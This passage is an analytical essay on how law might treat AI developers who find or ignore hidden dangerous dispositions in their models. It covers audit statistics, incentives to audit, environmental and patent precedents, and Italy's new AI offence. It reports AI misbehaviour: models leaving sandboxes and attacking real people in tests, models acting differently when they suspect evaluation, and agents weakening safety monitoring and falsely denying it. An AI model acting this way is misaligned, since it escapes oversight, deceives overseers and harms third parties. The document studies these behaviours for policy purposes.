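In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a 15% chance is far too low. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is a higher standard still. Courts do not express it as a percentage, but the ten-to-one principle mentioned earlier implies about 91%. One flag would not even justify taking the coding assistant off the market for a month, which required a chance of more than 20% in the earlier example.

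For a single flag to meet the civil standard in this example, the test would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of sound models. To reach a 91% probability, it would have to flag fewer than 0.09%. Showing a rate that low with reasonable confidence would take testing about 3,300 sound models without a false alarm. None of the experiments on whole models tested nearly that many. *AuditBench* had no sound models, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one control for each backdoor.

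The value of a flag also depends on why the auditors chose the model. If they tested only models that an insider had warned about, and 30% of those were dangerous, the same flag would be right about 89% of the time. Nobody knows what share of commercial models have dangerous dispositions, so any exact figure given in court is suspect.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search with an even lower base rate, for cases where the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and had a Claude model review those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Flagging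 was a sensible way to narrow the search, but it would have been unreasonable to treat each flag as an accusation.

The coding assistant's auditors have better evidence than a flag, because they measured the harmful behaviour directly. If the true rate of flawed code were 2%, they would expect about two flawed replies to 100 hospital requests, so the 40 they found are very unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining doubts are whether their software counted the flaws correctly and whether the hospital tasks were really the same as the others.

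Luck matters more when the effect is small. With only 100 requests of each kind, a gap like the one CrowdStrike measured could easily have arisen by chance, which is one reason the company made thousands of requests. Luck also matters more when auditors test many possible triggers. If they compared 200 kinds of client and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would expect about ten false alarms. Repeating those ten comparisons with new prompts would rule out most of them.

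### When a second test helps

A second test can make a finding much more reliable. Suppose the regulator retests the flagged models with another method that has the same error rates but independent errors. The second test would flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous models but only 2 or 3 of the 50 sound ones. A model that failed both tests would have about a 77% chance of being dangerous, which is enough for the civil standard but below 91%. If it also failed a third such test, the chance would rise to about 98%.

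Independence is hard to achieve, though. Many audits use an AI model to judge whether a reply was harmful, and two audits with the same judge will share its mistakes. When Lamerton and Roger checked their judge against human labels on 50 conversations, its verdicts differed from the labels on five, all of them false alarms. Two methods can also detect the same innocent fact. If a developer trained a model to handle a suspicious phrase safely, a probe and a weight comparison might both show that the phrase is important to the model.

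Failing both tests is much weaker evidence of danger if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the sound models that failed the first test also failed the second, about 25 of them would remain alongside the 8 dangerous ones. A model that failed both tests would then have about a 25% chance of being dangerous, rather than 77%. An expert who multiplied the error rates would greatly overstate the case against the developer.

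Tests are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor to check the commands that their agents issued. The first stage looked at each command by itself. It caught every malicious upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The second stage used the conversation to check whether the user's request justified the command, which reduced the false alarm rate to 1.73% without missing any malicious uploads. But all the malicious uploads were identical, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks.

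A convincing case about the coding assistant might combine the measured 40% with an experiment in which suppressing an internal feature made the hospital code safer. A separate team should repeat the measurement with its own prompts and its own way of counting flaws, which would add much more than three teams running the same software.

### Findings that are rates

Most published findings about commercial models are rates, although calling a model "dangerous" or "sound" keeps the arithmetic simple. These rates also come from dispositions that researchers did not create for the test, unlike the planted backdoors.

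Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set for Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the hacking safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

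In November 2026, Anthropic published how often three models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox, a closed test environment that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The gap between 39% and 3.1% is large enough to matter by almost any standard. A difference as small as 3.3% versus 3.1% means very little, because Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish it from chance.

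If a law defined a dangerous disposition by a threshold rate, it would also have to specify the test scenarios, because the rate depends on them as well as on the model. With a threshold of 5%, for example, Mythos 5 would count as dangerous and the other two models would not. But if a developer doubled the number of scenarios by adding ones that gave the model no reason to leave the sandbox, Mythos 5's rate would fall from 39% to 19.5%, although the model had not changed. Some of the scenarios would also have to be kept secret so that developers could not train for the test.

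A low rate can also be serious if the opportunity arises often. At a rate of 3.1%, a model that faced 100 similar and independent opportunities to leave its sandbox would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once. This doesn't mean that it misbehaves in 3.1% of its ordinary work, where such opportunities may be rare.

Measured rates can be too low because a monitor misses cases. UK AISI repeatedly adjusted its monitor for cheating to reduce false positives, then used examples identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. UK AISI describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. Reporting lower bounds is sensible for research, but a regulator that wants to know whether a model exceeds a limit also needs an upper bound.

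### Models that suspect a test

A rate measured in a test is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way outside it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility is weaker than believing it, and the thought may not have affected what the model did, so the figure alone does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

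A clean result is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test cases, but mentions in 96% of them that it might be in a test. If it would act the same in real use, this is good evidence that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.3%. If auditors trusted only the other 40 cases, they could rule out only rates above about 7%. Even in those 40, the model might have had suspicions that it did not express.

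Researchers can check a model's activations for signs that it suspects a test without saying so. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to do this in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator reviewed the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test seemed to influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes the model act better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the measured rates for the effect of test awareness.

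If a model detects signs that it is being tested, the finding could understate or exaggerate the danger. The model may behave unusually well in order to pass, so the test misses a dangerous disposition. The test may also exaggerate the danger, because a model that treats the scenario as a simulation may do things it would avoid if people appeared to be at risk. A developer facing a bad finding would naturally prefer to explain it as exaggeration.

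*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to be wary of that defence. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is still dangerous, and the researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

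A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens a clean result more than a bad one. A developer that relies on a clean audit should have to show that the model behaves the same when nothing suggests a test, for example by repeating the scenarios in settings that closely resemble ordinary use.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A statute that accepted a clean result on one named test as proof of safety could therefore protect people less with each new generation of models.

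## Whether liability would make developers stop looking

Developers are best placed to find dangerous dispositions in their own models, because they have the weights, the training data and engineers who know both. They also decide how hard to look. If every finding brought a penalty, the coding assistant's developer could avoid it by never testing the assistant on hospital software, which would make hospitals no safer and leave the regulator with no audit to read.

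### Why a company might prefer not to know

Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1990s. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a company that does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a good reason to investigate, because it can then spend heavily on precautions if the danger is serious and save the money if it is not. The company gains as much from the information as society does, so strict liability leads it to do the right amount of research. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) explain in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule, such as whether courts look only at a company's precautions or also at whether it investigated.

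Shavell's model assumes that a company that investigates is no more likely to be sued or fined than one that does not, which leaves out the main worry about AI audits. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied the opposite case, in which an audit leaves documents that a regulator can obtain and alerts employees to problems they may disclose.

Suppose a fault does $3 million of harm, and the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering it if the company has investigated but only a 15% chance if it has not. If the fine is $10 million, a company that has investigated expects to pay $3 million, the full cost of the harm, so it will repair the fault whenever the repair costs less than that. A company that has not investigated expects to pay only $1.5 million. Pfaff and Sanchirico would set a higher fine for companies that have not investigated. If that fine were $20 million,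 these companies would also expect to pay $3 million and would no longer save money by staying ignorant.

A regulator can rarely see how hard a company has looked for faults, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using indirect signs. If the regulator learned of a fault from the company's own audit report, the company must have looked, so the fine should be lower. They also propose "inverse negligence", an extra fine for a fault the company would have repaired if it had known. A developer that had never tested its assistant on hospital software would pay this extra fine for a fault there if the test was cheap and the repair obviously worthwhile.

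The problem can be worse when the wrongdoers are employees. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyses companies that must pay for their employees' crimes, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates the problem with an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one in five cases, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the authorities detect half the cases, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two crimes but leaves the company worse off, and a larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

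As a remedy, Arlen and Kraakman propose making part of the penalty depend on whether the company monitored, investigated and reported. Under their proposal, a company that did all three would still pay for the harm, because otherwise it would have too little reason to prevent wrongdoing in other ways.

Their analysis applies most directly to an engineer tempted to plant a backdoor, since the engineer may give up the plan if the company checks training data carefully. It applies less well to accidental faults. When old hospital code influences a model, there is nobody to deter, so the only benefit of an audit is the repair that follows.

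### One audit in numbers

Suppose an audit of a new model costs $1 million (all figures are invented). The model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous disposition, and if it does, the audit has an 80% chance of finding it. An unrepaired disposition would cost the company an expected $50 million in damages. A repair costs $10 million and removes the risk.

The audit therefore has an 8% chance of finding something, and each finding saves the company $40 million. That makes the audit worth 0.08 × $40 million, or $3.2 million, which is more than it costs, so the company runs it. If the law adds a $30 million penalty for any finding, a finding saves only $10 million. The audit is then worth $0.8 million, less than it costs, and the company has no financial reason to run it.

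The table compares the company's total expected costs, including damages for dispositions that it misses or never looks for.

| Rule, in addition to liability for harm | Expected cost without the audit | Expected cost with the audit | Does the company look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 million | $2.8 million | Yes |
| $30 million penalty for any finding | $5.0 million | $5.2 million | No |
| $30 million penalty only for concealing a finding | $5.0 million | $2.8 million | Yes |
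| $30 million penalty for any finding, and a $5 million fine for not testing | $10.0 million | $5.2 million | Yes |

In general, an audit is worthwhile for the developer if *rs* × (*V* − *P*) > *A*, where *r* is the chance that the model has the disposition, *s* is the chance that the audit finds it if so, *V* is the amount a repair saves, *P* is the penalty for a finding and *A* is the cost of the audit. In this example, the developer would skip the audit if the penalty were above $27.5 million.

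Penalising only concealment restores the incentive to look, because a company that reports its findings never pays a penalty. But the table leaves out the cost of reporting. If a report led to delays and lost sales worth more than $27.5 million, the company would again prefer not to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that companies learn more about their products when they are allowed to keep bad news from customers. Forcing companies to publish everything gives customers more of what companies know, but companies then learn less, so either rule can be better for the public. Requiring a confidential first report to a regulator would discourage audits less than requiring an immediate public announcement.

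The $5 million fine for not testing can work even if the regulator seldom imposes it. It only has to add $0.2 million to the expected cost of not looking, so a 4% chance of being caught would be enough. The danger is that the company could avoid the fine with a $100,000 audit designed to find nothing. Its total expected cost would then be $5.1 million, slightly less than with a serious audit. If the $30 million penalty applied only to concealment, a serious audit would bring the total down to $2.8 million and a sham one would be a waste of money. A duty to test therefore works much better if companies are not punished for what they find.

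People who want to punish the risk can reply that the example assumes nobody else will find the fault. If outsiders found at least one in twelve of the faults a company had not looked for, and the company then paid the same $30 million, a serious audit would again be worthwhile. The state could therefore keep the penalty and pay for more outside testing. It is doubtful that outsiders could find that many when a fault has an obscure trigger and only the developer has the weights.

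Insurance can also discourage developers from looking. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may prefer to buy insurance without knowing how dangerous its product is, because learning bad news would raise its costs. An insurer could respond by asking for an audit before insuring a model.

### What happened with environmental audits

In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known of the violations otherwise.

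Cases like this led governments to try softer rules. By 2000, 21 states had given companies some right to keep environmental audit reports out of court, and some also offered immunity for violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was more cautious. Its 1995 Audit Policy waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days (originally ten) and corrects it within 60. The company may still have to pay back what it saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

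The EPA pointed to the large number of disclosures as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared disclosures made from 1994 to 1999 with violations the agency found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy but 17.0% of those the agency found. Of 600 violations in one EPA newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell officials about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines, before any reduction, also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious. Companies may have hidden the serious violations or quietly fixed them, but the policy's exclusions probably account for part of the difference.

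Fear of being caught seems to have prompted many of the disclosures. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled out their industry. A promise of leniency may therefore prompt few disclosures if nobody is checking.

Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, among the nearly 3,500 that used the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. Facilities that had disclosed violations later faced fewer inspections and had better compliance records. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), also reports better environmental performance. However, the facilities chose whether to disclose, so some may have been about to improve anyway. In a 2008 draft, Toffel and Short found strong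 evidence of these effects among facilities with clean records but none among those with worse histories.

Research on hazardous waste has had mixed results. Sarah Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (2007) found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected soon afterwards. Her earlier work suggested that federal and state audit policies had improved compliance. But Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among Michigan companies that produced hazardous waste.

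Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Pollution tended to fall where companies could keep their audits private or receive limited immunity. It rose where immunity was sweeping, which they attribute to companies having less reason to prevent pollution. This supports Arlen and Kraakman's advice to reduce, but not remove, the penalty for companies that investigate.

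These results apply only partly to AI. Environmental auditors usually compare emissions with a written limit, using instruments of known accuracy, while AI auditors are often looking for a fault that nobody has described. EPA inspectors could also visit factories, but no American agency has a comparable power to inspect AI models. Leniency might therefore produce fewer disclosures from AI developers than it did from factories. The studies also measured only disclosures, pollution and compliance, so they don't show how many audits companies skipped for fear of liability.

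### Patents that engineers avoid reading

American courts can award up to three times the normal damages against a company that wilfully infringes a patent. A company normally has to know about a patent to infringe it wilfully, so some lawyers have told engineers not to read other people's patents. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley described this practice in *Ignoring Patents* (2008). The Federal Trade Commission reported testimony about it in 2003 and recommended that a company face extra damages only if it had received written notice or copied an invention deliberately. In 2011 Congress made a narrower change, which stopped patent owners from using a company's failure to obtain legal advice as proof of wilful infringement.

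Patent law penalises knowledge itself, so it is the closest legal parallel to a penalty on findings. But the evidence on its effects is mostly statements by lawyers and companies, and it does not show how much useful reading of patents the rule prevented. An engineer who avoids reading patents also loses less than an AI developer that avoids testing, because many patents are hard to read and teach an engineer little, while a developer that stops testing will soon sell a worse product.

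Extra damages for knowledge could, in one respect, discourage AI audits more than they discourage reading patents, because repairs to models often fail. Suppose the $10 million repair in the earlier example works only 70% of the time, and courts triple the $50 million in damages if a company's records show that it knew about the fault. A company that finds the fault then expects to pay $10 million plus 30% of $150 million, or $55 million. If it had never looked, it would expect to pay $50 million. Without the tripling, it would expect to pay only $25 million after finding the fault, and the audit would be worthwhile.

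The company could also shelve the model, but then it would lose the product. Courts could preserve the incentive to look for dangerous dispositions by reserving extra damages for developers that released a model without seriously trying to repair and retest it. They could still award those damages for the silent release of the coding assistant.

### Security reports that lawyers keep short

Evidence from cybersecurity is more directly relevant, because the companies and technical records are similar. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators themselves so they can claim legal privilege, which keeps some communications out of court. To protect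 that claim, the lawyers may tell the investigators to leave recommendations out of their report or not to write one. They may also limit who can see the findings, so the staff responsible for preventing further attacks learn less about what happened.

Lawyers have reason to be careful. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a report on its 2019 data breach, even though the investigators had worked under the direction of the bank's lawyers. The court decided that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway for business reasons.

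The interviews show how fear of litigation changes what people write down, but not how common each practice is. They also concern companies that have already suffered a breach and expect lawsuits. Before a model is released, no one has been harmed and a lawsuit is more distant, so engineers may write more freely.

If the same habits spread to AI, the coding assistant's auditors might tell a lawyer about the 40% by phone and never send the engineers a table of the prompts that caused it. The company would have looked for problems, as the theory recommends, but its engineers would have to repair the model from a vague description, and a regulator that counted audits would not notice.

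### Safety records in court

Lawyers are already thinking about what AI companies have written. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain*, an October Axios column, that the companies have created an unusually rich record of the harms they foresaw. Product liability cases often depend on whether a harm was foreseeable, and punitive damages on whether the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and expect company lawyers to press for less of it.

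The column makes a prediction and cites no case in which a lawyer stopped an audit, but there is a well-documented precedent in the car industry. For years, General Motors failed to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that the company later linked to 124 deaths. A 2008 training presentation had advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" in written reports. An investigation that the company commissioned found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. This caution about records did not protect General Motors in the end, since it agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over concealing the defect.

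A developer that acts on its findings may want a record of them. VandeHei and Allen acknowledge that AI companies will tell juries they gave frequent warnings and worked hard to protect users. Monroy advises companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* to document their controls, because jurors may otherwise treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts use a system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took proper care. A developer would struggle to rely on such evidence without showing how it had tested the system.

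The record therefore hurts a developer that read about the 40% and released the assistant silently, and helps one that repaired it. The case is harder when a developer tried a repair and wrongly believed it had worked. American evidence law offers that developer little protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The rule does not cover improvements made before anyone was hurt, and many courts have held that it does not cover reports investigating an accident either.

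A legislature could extend the protection to audits carried out before release. The law could bar plaintiffs from using an audit report to prove that the developer had trained the model badly, but let them use it to prove what the developer knew when it released the model. The developer would then lose nothing by auditing the model, as long as it acted sensibly on what it found.

### What OpenAI published

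OpenAI's recent behaviour counts against the strongest version of the fear that liability would make developers stop looking. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI published all this even though plaintiffs would foreseeably quote it, and it was already facing a lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face when it published the material from the last few weeks. Anthropic also searched its records for break-ins and published the results.

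The evidence is limited, though. After the break-in became public, staying silent would also have hurt OpenAI, because customers, employees and officials were asking questions. OpenAI also chose what to publish and when. Information Age reported that one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government data portal in June and that the government did not hear about it until September. California alleges that the company later admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents far more often than it had said publicly. Most of the published cases also concern things that agents did, and a company might be less willing to announce a disposition that had not yet caused any incident and that nobody outside the company suspected.

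California's complaint may affect what developers disclose. A company that wants to avoid a similar claim could publish everything, or it could publish nothing so that a prosecutor has no statement to call misleading. A duty to report would rule out the second option.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It is unclear from the public facts who is right, and neither side has said that fear of liability was the reason, so the episode is poor evidence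 about the effect of liability. The three researchers say they fear the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, findings could stay inside the company whether or not developers are liable.

### Wilful blindness

Wilful blindness is the best known of several ways the law stops people benefiting from ignorance. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for relevant patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had known enough to be liable. For wilful blindness, it required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

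A developer that skips an audit will usually fall outside this rule. In the worked example, the chance that the model has a dangerous disposition is 10%, which is not a high probability. Failing to commission a test also may not count as a deliberate step. The case against the developer would be much stronger if an engineer had warned that the hospital code looked strange and a manager had then cancelled the next round of tests.

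The doctrine of wilful blindness is therefore most useful once somebody has a specific suspicion. That gives a cynical company a reason to also avoid early, informal checks, since they create suspicions. Applying the doctrine too loosely would also be unfair. Every developer knows that some models have hidden faults, and if that general knowledge were enough, almost any release could count as wilful blindness.

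### What a developer should have known

Under negligence law, a court can hold a developer liable for a danger it never suspected if a reasonable developer would have discovered it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly decide that a developer of coding tools should compare the code its tool writes for different kinds of customers, even if none of its competitors does.

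Even a modest chance of such a ruling can change the incentives. In the example with tripled damages and unreliable repairs, it was cheaper for the company not to test. Testing would become cheaper again if courts treated a company that had not tested as if it had known about the fault more than about one time in seven.

A "should have known" rule is limited because somebody must prove what a reasonable audit would have found. A developer selling a coding assistant to hospitals should obviously test it on hospital software, but can't be expected to try every possible password. Even the best tool in *AuditBench* often missed behaviours known to be there, so a developer could argue that a careful audit would have missed the fault too. Most serious crimes also require more than proof that the defendant should have known.

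### Compulsory tests

A legislature can avoid arguments about what was reasonable by requiring particular tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate how much companies learn about their products, it should also make them disclose everything they find, since disclosure could no longer discourage research. Their examples show that real rules fall far short of this. American bicycle makers must test brakes with a rider weighing 150 pounds but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

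AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date faster. A rule that required developers to test code for hospitals might miss problems in code for water companies. A better rule would require each developer to test the uses it expects, vary the type of customer and keep the raw results. The regulator would add some secret tests. Developers could still choose weak tests, so inspectors would need to read some of the results and not just check that a file exists.

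### Outside auditors

An outside auditor doesn't necessarily share the developer's wish to remain ignorant, but can easily come to share it. Arlen and Kraakman warn that companies often withhold important information from outsiders and can quietly persuade the people they pay to overlook a problem. Outside auditors also do nothing to make the company report what its own staff have found.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how serious the conflict of interest can be. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in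 the air, but independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited reduced pollution.

The principle should carry over to AI, although it is harder to check an audit for hidden triggers than one for chimney smoke. A regulator could assign auditors to developers, pay the auditors from an industry levy, and have a second team audit some of the same models without telling the first. The auditors would find more with access to the weights and training data, but that access would make leaks more likely. There may also be too few qualified people who neither work for a developer nor hope to.

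## Whether the rule can be written narrowly enough

A legislature that wants to punish the silent release of the coding assistant has to define the offence so that it does not also cover a failed repair, a software update or a laboratory experiment. Legislators wrote most of the offences that might apply with guns, germs and fires in mind, but Italy now has one for AI.

### Italy's Article 437-bis

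Since 30 September 2026, Article 437-bis of Italy's criminal code has made it a crime to leave safety measures out of certain AI systems if this puts people in danger, even when nobody is hurt. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) says the offence covers missing technical safeguards and missing human oversight in "high-risk" systems, a category from the EU AI Act. Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* says a developer can commit the offence during design, training, production or marketing. Altering a high-risk system is a separate offence under the same article.

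The government approved a draft decree on 10 June and the final version on 4 August. Accounts of the draft's penalties differ. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI* gives three to ten years for any tampering. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, gives a lower range where only individuals are in danger. The table uses Rinaldini's figures for the draft and NT+ Diritto's for the published decree.

| Conduct | Who or what is in danger | Draft | Published decree |
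|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting safety measures | An individual | 1–5 years | 1–5 years |
| Omitting safety measures | The public | 2–8 years | 1–5 years |
| Omitting safety measures | National security | 2–8 years | 2–8 years |
| Altering a system | An individual | 2–6 years | 2–6 years |
| Altering a system | The public | 3–10 years | 2–6 years |
| Altering a system | National security | 3–10 years | 3–10 years |

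Endangering the public now carries the same range of sentences as endangering one person. That is an odd change for a law on AI, since a fault in one model can affect thousands of people at once.

The draft punished gross negligence as well as intent. For gross negligence it cut the sentence by a sixth to a third, so the ordinary range of one to five years became eight months to four years and two months. NT+ Diritto's summary of the published decree does not mention the fault standard. The decree probably kept the negligence clause, because the 2025 law that authorised it called for an offence covering both intent and negligence. Without that clause the offence would cover only intent, since Italian law punishes negligence as a crime of this kind only where a statute expressly says so.

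Companies would also face fines of 600 to 1,000 units under the draft, according to Rinaldini. Italian law values a unit at roughly €258 to €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the fine would be between about €155,000 and €1.5 million. That would matter little to a large developer, though a ban on contracts with public bodies, which the draft also allowed, might matter more.

Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a company is liable only if someone working for it committed the crime in its interest or to its advantage, such as by skipping safety checks to save money or launch sooner. A purely formal breach of the AI Act or an isolated error by an algorithm is not enough. But Rinaldini points out that a court can hold the company liable without identifying the individual. That would help prosecutors when the auditor knows about the 40%, the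 salesperson knows about the hospital contracts, and it is hard to tell who should have stopped the release.

### What Meta objected to

In July, while parliament was examining the draft, Meta sent parliamentary committees a list of objections, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*. Its main objection was that the draft required measures "suitable" to prevent malfunctions without specifying which measures were suitable. The draft referred to no technical standard and offered no safe harbour. A company could comply fully with the AI Act, obtain a certificate and still face prosecution, because a judge would decide after the event which measures it should have taken.

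Safety offences often use general words like this. English employers have had to do what is "reasonably practicable" since 1974, and most manage to work out what that means. But they have decades of cases and inspectors' advice to help them, while AI developers have very little. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, judges will probably ask whether a measure would have prevented typical malfunctions, not the particular one in the case. That is fairer to developers, but they still can't be sure what is required. Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, had already criticised the law that authorised the decree for leading to new offences without setting clear criteria for them.

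Meta also feared prison sentences for technical decisions that engineers made in good faith. The draft already excluded ordinary carelessness, since it required at least gross negligence. According to Rinaldini, the explanatory report in the Italian Government's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) took this threshold from the Italian rule on medical errors. That rule protects doctors who follow recognised clinical guidelines, but AI developers have no equivalent, so the comparison offers them less reassurance. Rinaldini thinks punishing every technical error would have amounted to strict liability and driven careful companies out of the market. She hopes courts will not reach the same result by interpreting gross negligence too broadly.

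A third objection concerned the word "alteration", which neither the draft nor the AI Act defines. Meta thought it might include routine updates and testing. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, also worried that developers might be held responsible for changes other people made to a system after release. The explanatory report describes the alteration offence as a closing provision for danger that comes from active, external manipulation. On that reading, the offence would not cover ordinary updates or developers whose models someone else has tampered with. It is less clear whether it would cover an engineer who planted a backdoor, since the manipulation would be active but not obviously external.

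Meta's broadest claim, that a criminal offence has no basis in the AI Act, is its weakest, because Meta concedes in the same document that the Act leaves member states discretion over criminal law. The Act itself relies on administrative fines, and Meta reports that Denmark is the only other member state to have added criminal provisions, which stop at fines. The argument is stronger on practical grounds, since a product that is lawful in the other 26 member states could lead to prosecution in Italy, and developers might respond by removing useful features from the Italian version.

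The final text moved closer to Meta's position on two points. It lowered the penalties for endangering the public, and it added a separate rule for professional users who intentionally leave out human oversight. Meta had complained that the draft applied to "anyone" in the supply chain, whatever their role. The government did not concede the main points. It kept the offence and prison sentences, and NT+ Diritto's account mentions no safe harbour.

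### A crime in force before the duties behind it

Meta noticed a timing problem that may matter more in practice than any of these objections. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, about 14 months after Article 437-bis took effect. NT+ Diritto describes the offence as omitting measures "laid down" for high-risk systems. If those are the AI Act's measures, the offence covers little until the postponed duties apply.

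A defendant could support this reading by citing the authorising law, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which creates no duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. A prosecutor could reply that other rules, such as those on medical devices, already require safety measures. Until a court decides, a developer cannot tell whether the offence covers almost no conduct or a very wide range of it.

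Meta proposed punishing a company only for breaching a duty that the AI Act places on it in its particular role, and only to the extent that it actually controls the system. Developers could then look up what they must do. But a developer could also knowingly release a dangerous model without penalty if no existing duty covered the danger, and hidden dispositions are among the faults that the drafters of a duty are most likely to have missed.

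### A backdoored model is not a "high-risk system"

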